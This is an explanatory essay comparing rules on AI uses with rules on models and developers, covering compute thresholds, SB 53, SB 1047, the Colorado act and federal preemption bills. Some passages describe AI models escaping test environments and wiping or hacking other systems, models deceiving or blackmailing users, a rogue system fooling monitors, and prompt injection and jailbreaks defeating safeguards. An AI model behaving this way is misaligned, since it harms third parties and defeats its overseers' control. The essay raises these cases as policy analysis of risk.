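# Regulate uses, not models: where rules on AI risk should attach

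## What can a rule on AI attach to?

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) to try to limit the harm it does without losing its benefits. A law can forbid a harmful act, set conditions on using AI for a purpose such as hiring, or put duties on whoever builds a certain sort of AI model or on companies above a certain size. Lawmakers have tried all of these. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count over 1,200 AI bills in American state legislatures in 2025 alone, of which almost 150 became law, and complain that the media call all of it "AI legislation" whatever it targets. One of the main disputes in the field is whether to regulate only the uses of AI or also put rules on the most capable models and their developers.

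### From developer to user

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, define a present-day AI model as an architecture plus its trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. An AI system is the model plus whatever makes it usable, including at least an interface for input and output. For example, GPT-4o is a model, and ChatGPT, the chat service through which most people used it, is a system.

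Curl and Rozenshtein divide the chain of people and firms between a model and any harm into seven stages: chip makers, cloud computing providers, data suppliers, model developers, the deployers of applications, platforms such as marketplaces and social networks, and end users. The debate over regulating uses or models mostly concerns the developer, who builds the model; the deployer, who puts it to work in a product or an organisation; and the user, who types the request or acts on the answer. One company can have several of these roles, as OpenAI does when it builds a GPT model and offers it to the public in ChatGPT, so Curl and Rozenshtein advise lawmakers to regulate by role rather than by company.

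For a single-purpose tool, it hardly matters whether a rule targets the tool or its use. The developer of a program that only ranks job applications knows what it is for and can test it on job applications. A rule about the program would cover much the same activity as a rule about automated hiring.

A general-purpose model can do many different tasks and fit into many different products. The same model can rank applicants, summarise a contract or look for security holes in a company's network. When training ends, the developer knows the model better than anyone but does not know who will use it for what. The deployer knows the purpose but often rents access to the model and cannot look inside it. The user may know only what they intend to do with it. Each of them can therefore prevent some harms but not others, and a lawmaker who targets only one of them will miss some harms that the others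 could have prevented.

Even the distinction between model and system can decide a court case. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which the court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because components they had added around the model had led it to produce the material.

### Triggers and duties

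A law's trigger is the condition that brings someone under it, and its duties are what that person must then do. People often fail to distinguish the two, which causes much confusion about AI law.

Many triggers are thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a group of experts for the state's governor, describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value. For example, the Federal Reserve scrutinizes American banks more closely if they have $250 billion or more in assets. For AI, the report lists four kinds of quantity: facts about the developer (such as its number of employees), the cost of building the model (including computing), facts about the model (such as its score on a hacking test) and the model's impact (such as its number of commercial users). A developer can estimate how much computing it will use before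 training starts, but it learns the test scores only once the model exists and the number of users only after release. A trigger that can't be measured until release is a poor basis for duties that should apply during training.

California's SB 53 of 2025, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, has two triggers. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It must publish basic facts about the model on release and report serious safety incidents to the state. If the company and its affiliates also took in more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it counts as a "large" frontier developer and must also write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. These thresholds determine only which companies are covered, and the legislature could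 have attached the same duties to quite different triggers.

### Four kinds of rule

A conduct-based rule punishes a harmful act, such as fraud, whether or not AI was involved. It usually applies after the act has occurred. Most of these rules are older than AI. Curl and Rozenshtein note that existing law already covers hacking, defamation and malpractice, and a lawyer must check citations whether they come from a legal database or a chatbot.

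A use-based rule sets duties in advance for using AI in a given area. Colorado passed a typical one in May 2026, which takes effect in January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the act applies when automated technology materially influences a decision about someone's job, loan, insurance, healthcare, education or public benefits. The duties apply whether or not anyone has suffered discrimination.

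A model-based rule imposes duties when a model has a certain property, whatever people use the model for. The property is nearly always the amount of computing used in training, as in SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Such rules aim at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines the frontier directly, as performance no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests, but notes that regulators more commonly use thresholds of computing, revenue or spending.

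An entity-based rule applies to the developer instead. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, offer sample wording that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They also point out that a law can mix the kinds of rule, for instance by using a model's properties as the trigger and then imposing duties on all the company's risky activities. SB 53 is also a mixture.

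### Two meanings of "regulate uses"

The slogan "regulate uses, not models" can mean either a conduct-based or a use-based rule. Dean Ball, the policy writer who later co-wrote the paper on entity-based rules, drew this distinction in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, a May 2024 post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. He was answering Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, who had written that regulating by use or risk often covers more than regulating the technology does, as in the EU's AI Act. Ball replied that when people like himself or the AI researcher Yann LeCun oppose rules on models, they want governments to enforce the laws against murder, theft and fraud regardless of the tools used, and to amend them where AI makes a new crime possible, rather than to follow the EU's approach.

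Ball's example came from OpenAI's demonstration of GPT-4o that day. A researcher pointed a phone camera at his own face and asked the model to guess his emotional state, which it did. The AI Act prohibits using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. This rule is use-based because it specifies a technology, a task and a setting. A manager can legally read an employee's mood from their face, so a conduct-based rule would also let the manager ask the model to do it. The conduct-based rule would apply if the manager then used the answer to harass the employee, whether or not it came from the model.

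### How to count training compute

Model-based rules usually rest on a compute threshold, a number of computing operations that triggers the rule. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define training compute as the total number of operations a computer performs to train a model. An Nvidia A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations a second, so a week of training on one chip at that speed adds about 1.9 × 10^20 operations to the total.

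For a language model the total is easy to approximate. The model learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token it needs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. That gives six:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula in its guidelines for developers. Now invent a model with 200 billion parameters and train it on 15 trillion tokens:

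6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations

This is nearly twice the threshold of 10^25 above which the EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", but less than a fifth of the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53. The developer would have to train a model of the same size on about 83 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

The Commission also accepts an operation count calculated from hardware use: number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed per chip × the share of that speed achieved. Ten thousand chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and running at half that speed for 42 days, again give about 1.8 × 10^25 operations. With either method, the developer's estimate should be accurate to within 30%.

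Real models vary widely in training compute. *ÜberWeb* (2026) applies the formula to Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens, and gets 1.7 × 10^24. In *Thomson* (2026), the developers of the Thomson models estimated about 4.6 × 10^23 for their larger model and concluded that the EU's stricter tier did not apply to them.

The total can change a lot depending on which parameters are counted and what counts as training. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only some of their parameters, and both *ÜberWeb* and *Thomson* count only the active ones. If the invented model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its total would drop to 1.8 × 10^24, below both thresholds. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, while SB 53 adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The Commission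 also counts the computing used to generate private synthetic training data, even samples the developer threw away, but not the computing used for safety tests or to train a larger model whose outputs were used to train the smaller one.

### One model, three cases

Suppose the developer of the invented model, in its original form, spends $2 billion a year on AI research. Suppose also that a model-based rule starts at 10^25 operations and an entity-based rule at $1 billion of research spending, so that both apply. (With a threshold of 10^26, the model-based rule would drop out of everything that follows.)

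In case (a), an employer screens job applicants with a hiring product built on the model, and the product marks down qualified women. Ordinary anti-discrimination law, a conduct-based rule, holds the employer responsible for the result once a rejected applicant complains. The employer could have compared the scores of men and women before relying on them, or had someone read the rejected applications. A use-based rule like Colorado's binds the employer earlier. The employer must tell applicants about the technology before using it, explain a rejection within 30 days, and give them a way to correct wrong data and ask for human review, where that is commercially reasonable.

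The firm that sells the hiring product has duties under the Colorado act too, such as warning the employer of known limitations. The act calls this firm a "developer" even if it never trained a model. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the company that trained the model does not have these duties if it had no actual knowledge that its model would be used in such a tool. A model-based or entity-based rule would bind that company even before the employer bought the product. But at that stage the company could take only general steps. It could test the model for bias and document its limits for the firms that build on it, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* says the AI Act requires.

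Case (b) is a criminal who uses the model to break into a company's network and steal data. A conduct-based rule binds the criminal, but in practice it operates after the break-in, if the police find them. A use-based rule barely applies, because legislatures write such duties for activities like hiring or lending, not for hacking. A model-based rule binds the developer before release. The developer could have tested how well the model attacks networks, trained it to refuse, watched accounts for signs of an attack, or delayed the release. The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, has to take all its precautions before release, because it cannot monitor or withdraw copies on other people's machines. An entity-based rule could require the same tests and add company-wide duties, such as keeping a team to investigate misuse.

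Whether the developer had to do any of this depends on the law's duties as well as its trigger. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, but only if they kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An attack that a criminal directs step by step falls outside that part of the definition, even if the model was trained with well over 10^26 operations.

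In case (c), the developer is still testing the model, so there is no deployer or outside user. The model gets out of its test environment and wipes another company's servers. A conduct-based rule can reach the developer afterwards, most likely through a negligence suit in which a court would ask whether it had taken reasonable care, for example by cutting the test machines off from the internet. Curl and Rozenshtein report that a recent California law (AB 316) bars the defence that an AI acted autonomously. A use-based rule binds nobody, because nobody has put the model to use in any area the rule covers.

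Whether a model-based rule helps in case (c) depends on when its duties begin. The developer could work out before training that the model would pass the threshold of 10^25 operations, so the rule can apply in time. But if the only duty is to test before release, it comes too late. SB 53 avoids this problem for the largest developers. Their published plans must cover risks from using a model inside the company, and they must send the state summaries of those risks every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. An entity-based rule applies from the year the company's spending passes the line, whatever stage the model has reached. It can also cover matters that are not properties of a model, such as two that Ball and Ramakrishnan mention: failures to vet staff who might sabotage safety systems and failures to guard valuable algorithms from theft. The entity-based rule would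 still apply if the model that escaped had been a smaller experimental one, trained with a tenth of the computing and so below the model-based threshold.

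## Why regulate the uses of AI and leave the models alone?

Only a rule on models or their developers can require precautions against a model escaping during testing. Many investors, open-source developers and researchers still oppose such rules. Some doubt that this kind of harm is likely, and most think rules on models would cost a lot and do little against more likely harms.

### The motor and the blender

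The best-known argument comes from Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain and who compares AI to the electric motor. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he argues that the motor is a technology, while a blender or an electric car is an application of it. A regulator can work out what might go wrong with a blender and write rules to prevent it, but this is much harder for a motor that could end up in almost anything. In Ng's view, an AI model is like the motor and becomes an application only when engineers build it into a product, such as a tool for medical diagnosis.

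Ng uses the same comparison to argue against compute thresholds. A 100-horsepower motor suits a car and a 2-horsepower motor suits a blender, but either could power an armed drone or the machinery in a bioweapons laboratory. He thinks training compute is an equally poor guide to danger, because small models can also give bad medical advice or generate disinformation. He would rather scale duties by reach, so that a chat service with 100 million users would have to be more transparent to the public than a research project with 100 users.

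In *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), a letter against California's SB 1047, Ng argues that if motor makers had to pay whenever someone put a motor in a guided bomb, they would shut down or make only tiny motors, and we would lose dialysis machines as well as bombs. He was criticising a mid-2024 version of the bill, which he read as making developers liable for misuse that no developer can rule out. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan's summary, the final version required developers to take reasonable care and let the state seek damages for critical harms caused by a failure to do so. A developer can take reasonable care without guaranteeing that nobody will ever misuse its model.

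A bigger problem with the motor analogy is that governments do regulate some general-purpose inputs before anyone uses them. Quarries and demolition firms need explosives, but American law still requires a licence to make them. A laboratory must register with the federal government before it can hold the Ebola virus, however valuable its research. One misuse of these inputs can kill many people, and punishing the culprit afterwards can't undo the harm. Ng himself says it makes sense to regulate "biological products, and weapons". The analogy therefore depends heavily on the unsupported assumption that a frontier model is more like a motor than a virus sample.

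Ng's answer rests on low estimates of the danger. To illustrate, he multiplied three guesses about human extinction over the next 100 years and got one in 10 million: a 0.1% chance that a top AI system goes rogue, a 1% chance that other AI systems fail to stop it, and a 1% chance that it gains the means to kill everyone. Ng called his assumptions debatable, and the result is very sensitive to them. If each guess were 10%, the product would be one in 1,000. The second and third guesses also apply only once a top system has gone rogue, and a system that can fool its developer may well fool other monitors too.

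Another difference is that a motor turns only what someone has connected it to, while a model working as an agent chooses and carries out its own steps and can therefore do harm that no user intended.

### What a model cannot see

Ng's letter borrows a more general argument from *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that whether an output does harm usually depends on context that the model does not have. Their example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving away passwords. A good phishing email looks like ordinary business email. The harmful part is the attachment or the fake login page behind the link, and a model can write the email without access to either. If the developer trains the model to refuse such requests, it will also refuse honest marketers. Email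 filters and browsers can inspect the link, so they are a better place to stop the attack.

This argument is convincing for phishing but less convincing for some other harms. A detailed recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous whatever the reader says it is for. A developer that runs the model on its own servers also sees more than one message at a time, so it could notice an account that requests 10,000 nearly identical emails pretending to be from a bank. I think training alone can't make a model safe, but the developer can still do useful things.

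Developers of open-weight models can't monitor users' accounts. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, defends these developers in a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, arguing that a model's creator can no more prevent every harmful use than the developer of a web browser or a calculator can. If the law made creators liable anyway, he argues, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could offer such tools. He would instead regulate high-risk uses in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure, whereas Ball wanted conduct-based rules. People who think a model could do great damage conclude instead that the law should make developers take precautions before release.

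In 2024, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a marginal-risk test for open-weight models, which assesses the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. The analyst first describes a specific threat, then works out how large the risk is without the model and how well existing defences handle it. The analyst then looks for evidence that the model increases the risk and considers how easily defenders could adapt. For phishing, this means comparing the model with criminals who already write convincing emails, and taking account of the spam filters that already catch many phishing emails.

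How much risk a new model seems to add depends on the baseline. If analysts compare each new model with the models already available, every release may seem to add only a little risk while the total grows a lot. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, avoids this problem. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find in similar form outside general-purpose models.

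### Protocols, start-ups and existing law

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm, has turned the case for regulating uses into a programme for legislators. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, wrote for the firm that American law regulated browsers and websites but not the protocols beneath them, such as TCP/IP for networking and SMTP for email. Developers could build freely on the protocols but were liable if they used them to break the law. Similarly, the law punishes someone who attacks a person with a hammer but has no special rules for making hammers. The comparison with protocols is loose, however, because a model can write a malicious program, while a protocol is only a set of rules for moving data.

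Perault also argues that rules on building models would hurt competition. A large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance but a start-up can't, so consumers would end up with fewer products to choose from. (Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups, so it has a stake in this.) The argument is good against rules with low thresholds but much weaker against SB 53, whose heavier duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue.

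Perault points out that laws on fraud, civil rights and consumer protection contain no exception for AI. He would spend money on enforcing them, for example by training prosecutors to build cases that involve AI. A rule about how engineers build a model doesn't affect whether someone who uses it to cheat people is guilty of fraud.

### The cost of regulating uses

Rules on uses can be a heavier burden than rules on models, because far more people use AI than build it. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American frontier developers at five to ten. Their main example of an onerous use-based rule is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators seriously considered until mid-March 2025. Legislators in at least a dozen states have proposed the same basic framework.

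HB 1709 applied to AI systems that make decisions with a possible "material impact" on a consumer's access to jobs, banking, insurance, healthcare and the like, or on the terms they get. It would have required every developer, distributor and business user of such a system to write a risk management plan and an "algorithmic impact assessment". But the bill defined "decision" so broadly that it covered the small choices leading up to a big one.

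Suppose an employer advertises a job on social media. The platform's algorithm decides who sees the advert, which affects who can apply. Read literally, the bill would make the employer write both documents just to post the advert. It might require the same if the employer used a language model to help draft the job description. A judge might well reject this reading as absurd, but the employer would have to rely on the judge doing so. Ball and Ramakrishnan use a small business in their version of the example, but a mid-sized employer fits better because, by their own account, the bill exempted companies that the federal Small Business Administration counts as small.

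Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry about the indirect effects of such paperwork. Companies would probably leave decisions about AI to senior managers, and ordinary staff would experiment less. The two cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who argues that the economic benefits of a general-purpose technology come more from its spread than from its invention.

Colorado enacted a law of this type, SB 24-205, in 2024. The legislature repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect, and replaced it with the narrower law on notices and explanations that applies to case (a).

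Supporters of conduct-based rules can reply that they never wanted any of this. Under their rules, the employer can post the advert without writing anything and is penalized only for actual discrimination. But the law then acts only after the harm. The threat of punishment deters some people in advance, but it works best when the police can find the culprit and compensation can repair the damage. Neither is likely if an untraceable attacker causes thousands of deaths.

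### States for uses, Congress for development

Since late 2025, "regulate uses, not models" has also become a proposal about who should regulate what. The background is a dispute over whether federal law should preempt, or displace, state laws on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts. The moratorium would have blocked state rules on both uses and models. Later proposals have mostly tried to divide the subject between the states and Congress.

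Andreessen Horowitz proposed one such division in December 2025. In a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, Congress would take the lead on model development, because models cross state lines, and states would police harmful uses within their borders. The firm had also softened its opposition to rules on models. It now accepted that developers of more powerful models should have to publish some basic facts:

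- who built the model
- when they released it and what period its training data covers
- its intended uses, and the kinds of input and output it supports
- the languages it supports
- its terms of service or licence.

This is a model-based rule, but a mild one, because none of these facts is about danger. a16z warns that broader mandates could be unconstitutional if they are unduly burdensome or force companies to disclose information that is controversial or not factual. This free-speech argument would apply to many of the disclosures that safety advocates want. The firm also suggests that a federal office test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a biological attack or evading human control. That suggestion is hard to reconcile with the view that safety is never a property of the model.

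The White House's *National Policy Framework* (March 2026) goes further in limiting the states. It asks Congress to stop them from regulating AI development and from penalising developers when a third party breaks the law with their models. States could still enforce general laws, such as those against fraud, but could not "unduly burden" the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it. This is the conduct-based version of the slogan, and it could also undermine many use-based rules. For example, a state that copied the EU's ban on using AI to infer workers' emotions might struggle to defend it.

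The administration has also opposed individual state bills. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, died in the state senate after the administration sent a letter against it. Fiefia then unseated a state senator.

### Where does development end?

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would bar states for three years from "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States could still enforce general laws and regulate anything that happens at or after deployment. In return, the largest frontier developers would have to publish safety plans and hire federally licensed auditors.

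The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Public Citizen, a consumer group, called it "disastrous" in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

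It would also have been hard to apply. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that many state laws don't separate development from deployment. A law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive, but a law that required them to train or test a chatbot differently before release might not.

Suppose the seller of the hiring product in case (a) fine-tuned the general-purpose model on old job applications, and a state requires the seller to test the result for bias before selling it. Under the June draft, anyone who fine-tunes a model is a developer, and checking the model against safety thresholds before deployment is part of development. This suggests that the state's rule is void. But the draft also protects state laws on "offering" any product that incorporates a model, which suggests that the rule is valid, so a court would have to decide.

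The draft defines "deploy" in two ways. In its safety rules, deploying a model means making it available to a third party. In its preemption section, it means making the model available for use, whether or not a third party is involved. If a developer's own staff use a model for months before release, a state could argue that the model is already deployed and that the state can therefore regulate it, while the developer could cite the definition in the safety rules.

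In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which restricts state law mainly by subject. States could not impose new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas, all concerning catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. Bias in hiring is not a catastrophic risk, so the state's rule on the hiring product should survive. This is not certain, because the bill's protection for state rules on uses covers only those that impose no substantive obligations on developers over training, evaluation or release. The preemption section has no expiry date.

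The bill would regulate models directly. It combines a threshold of 10^26 operations with spending and revenue thresholds for the heavier duties, and it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress would take over much of the states' power to regulate frontier developers and use that power itself. The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte defends this as a uniform national standard in place of a patchwork of state rules. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomes the improvements but objects to the preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

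The bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 23 July and was pending there in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). One of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, had hoped the committee would take it up that month. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that he also wanted new language on containing AI systems, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Targeted News Service reports that Trahan published a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow.

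## Why regulate the most capable models or their developers?

The case for laws like the FRONTIER Act goes back to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by 24 researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The paper argued that governments can't safely wait to act until somebody puts a frontier model to use.

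### Why start with the developer?

The paper first argues that a model's abilities are hard to predict. A model's average error falls smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but a particular skill can improve suddenly. The paper's examples, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, are harmless, and researchers dispute how real the jumps are. Models also gain abilities after release. Users discovered that language models solve more problems when told to reason step by step, and a model with a search engine and a calculator can do more than the same model alone. If the developer doesn't know everything its model can do, a legislature would struggle to list the dangerous uses in advance.

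Safeguards also fail. People find prompts that get around a model's refusals, and an attacker can get an AI assistant to follow instructions hidden in an email.

Finally, models spread beyond their developers. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to build but far less to run. As a result, many more people could misuse a model than could build one. Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted the parameters on several websites. A thief could also take a model before its release.

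Anderljung and colleagues conclude that rules for particular sectors are useful but will miss some of the worst risks. Regulators can inspect hospitals and power companies, but not criminals or hostile governments. Having a few developers test their models is also cheaper than having every possible victim prepare for whatever those models can do.

The paper concedes that whether an output does harm may depend almost entirely on context that the developer can't see, which is also Narayanan and Kapoor's point about phishing. The argument therefore best fits severe harms, where one failure is too many. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the AI safety company Gladstone AI, made a similar distinction before a Canadian parliamentary committee. He said that nobody can count the uses of a system like ChatGPT, so regulating them one by one would be a losing game of whac-a-mole (transcript on openparliament.ca).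 He thought the law had to regulate the model to address extreme risks, but he also wanted rules on applications. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, puts more weight on applications, arguing that managing risks in the industries that use AI matters as much and that frontier developers can't do it alone.

Some harms can occur without a user causing them. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a model may learn to deceive people during training and its later users will have little ability to detect this. The users may be the victims if the model defrauds or blackmails them.

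### The evidence from 2026

Much of this was speculative in 2023. By November 2026, models had found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases, according to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026).

In December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model had never managed it. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access. The result is good evidence of the models' ability but weaker evidence of what would happen to a well-defended company.

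Case (c), in which a model escapes during testing, has also happened. Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases of AI agents escaping test environments and hacking other systems.

### What SB 1047 would have required

California's legislature tried to act on the frontier-risk argument in 2024. The final text of SB 1047, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices.

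The two conditions set similar thresholds. On the chips in the earlier example, running at half peak speed, 10^26 operations take about 56 million chip-hours, which cost more than $100 million if the price per chip-hour is above about $1.80. As computing gets cheaper, the $100 million condition would exclude more and more models that meet the operation-count condition. Starting in 2027, a state agency could change the operation count, but the dollar figure would rise only with inflation.

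Someone who fine-tuned a covered model would have become the developer of a new one if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A firm that spent $50,000 adapting a model to its customer service would not have had a developer's duties.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms":

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
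- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried them out or gave precise instructions
- the same level of harm from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a human did it
- other harms of comparable severity.

It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which is a form of the marginal-risk test.

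Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety plan that said how it would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown. It had to publish the plan but could redact it to protect trade secrets and public safety. The shutdown duty covered only copies that the developer controlled, so open-weight developers could comply with it.

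Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer would have to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent one. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release or use the model. Outside auditors would check compliance every year, and the developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

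The attorney general could sue for damages and ask a court to stop a violation. If a violation caused injury, theft or damage to property, or an imminent threat to public safety, the court could also impose a penalty of up to 10% of the model's training compute cost, or up to 30% for later violations. For a model with a training compute cost of $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million.

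### Would developers have paid for any misuse?

The final text does not support Ng's claim that SB 1047 would make developers pay for misuse that they could not prevent. Suppose the criminal in case (b) used a covered model to steal data worth $2 million. This is not a critical harm, so the developer would not have breached the bill's duty of care by failing to prevent it. (The state could seek a penalty over a small harm, but only if the developer had broken one of the bill's duties and so caused it.)

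Now suppose the criminal followed the model's precise instructions and did $600 million of damage to a power grid. This is a critical harm, but the state would still have to show that the developer had broken a duty. In deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider how good its safety plan was, whether it had followed the plan, how the plan compared with those of similar developers and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. A developer that did well on all four counts could expect to win the case.

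Ng's complaint fits the earlier drafts better. According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, one version counted a model's "hazardous" capabilities even if they would appear only after fine-tuning or other modification. The final version still required developers to consider such modifications. Anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, and nobody knew what a court would consider reasonable care then. A cautious lawyer might well have advised against releasing one. This is a real drawback, but a much smaller one than liability for every misuse.

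### The veto

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures* reports that start-ups and several Democratic members of Congress also opposed it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he made two main criticisms. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might turn out to be as dangerous or more so. It also applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions", whether or not anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

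Some evidence supports the first criticism. Anderljung and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used a narrow drug-discovery system to search for highly toxic molecules. It identified over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. They nevertheless leave such systems out of their proposal, because someone who builds a tool to design poisons knows what it is for and is easier to hold liable under other laws.

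The second criticism is weaker. SB 1047 put most of its duties on the company that trained the model and a few on the cloud providers that supplied the computing, so a shop that used the model to write product descriptions would have had none.

The first criticism implies that the law should cover more models, and the second that it should regulate uses. A law that satisfied both would have to assess small models as well as large ones in each setting where people use them, and would probably be much more burdensome than SB 1047. Newsom remained open to regulation, writing that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and asking a group of experts to advise on a new approach. One of the group's leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had vocally opposed the bill (Fortune, 2024).

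### Is training compute a good proxy for danger?

Many critics also objected that the amount of computing used in training is a poor guide to what a model can do, an argument Ball and Ramakrishnan develop at length. Their main example is o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024, the month of the veto. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, and it beat many frontier models at mathematics and at coding, which matters for cyberattacks.

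SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. A paper by Microsoft researchers suggests, perhaps wrongly, that it had about 100 billion parameters. By the usual formula, a model of that size would need about 167 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, 11 times as many as the invented model in the earlier example. Models like o1-mini also do better when they use more computing to answer a question, which a training threshold does not count. The threshold also ignores how many copies are working together, although a hundred small models might be more dangerous than one large one.

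Training compute is also getting harder to define. Laws already differ on whether to count synthetic data. Ball and Ramakrishnan add several other problems:

- If a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, does the repeated work count?
- Does an experimental technique count if it didn't improve the model?
- If a model keeps learning after release, does all its later use count as training?
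- If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, does the law cover a new model built on that design with less computing?

Lawmakers could answer all of these questions, but two states might answer them differently, and a developer could arrange its training to stay just below the threshold.

The threshold will also cover more models over time. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) notes that xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to pass 10^26 operations, in February 2025. It cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will be above that line by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The think tank wants a federal body to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly.

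Applying the law based on dangerous test results would be more accurate, but it would give developers a reason not to run the tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan also accept that nobody has found a model property that is a better proxy than compute. A compute threshold is easier to defend as a first filter for deciding who must test for danger than as a measure of danger itself. Some developers would then do unnecessary tests and paperwork because the threshold covers too many models. The o1-mini problem is more serious, because developers wouldn't have to test the models that the filter misses.

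### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose an entity-based trigger, such as spending $1 billion a year on research. The law would then cover OpenAI whether its next dangerous model was large or small. It could require OpenAI to report major new capabilities at regular intervals, so nobody would have to decide whether an updated model counted as a new one. The list of companies at the frontier also changes more slowly than the models.

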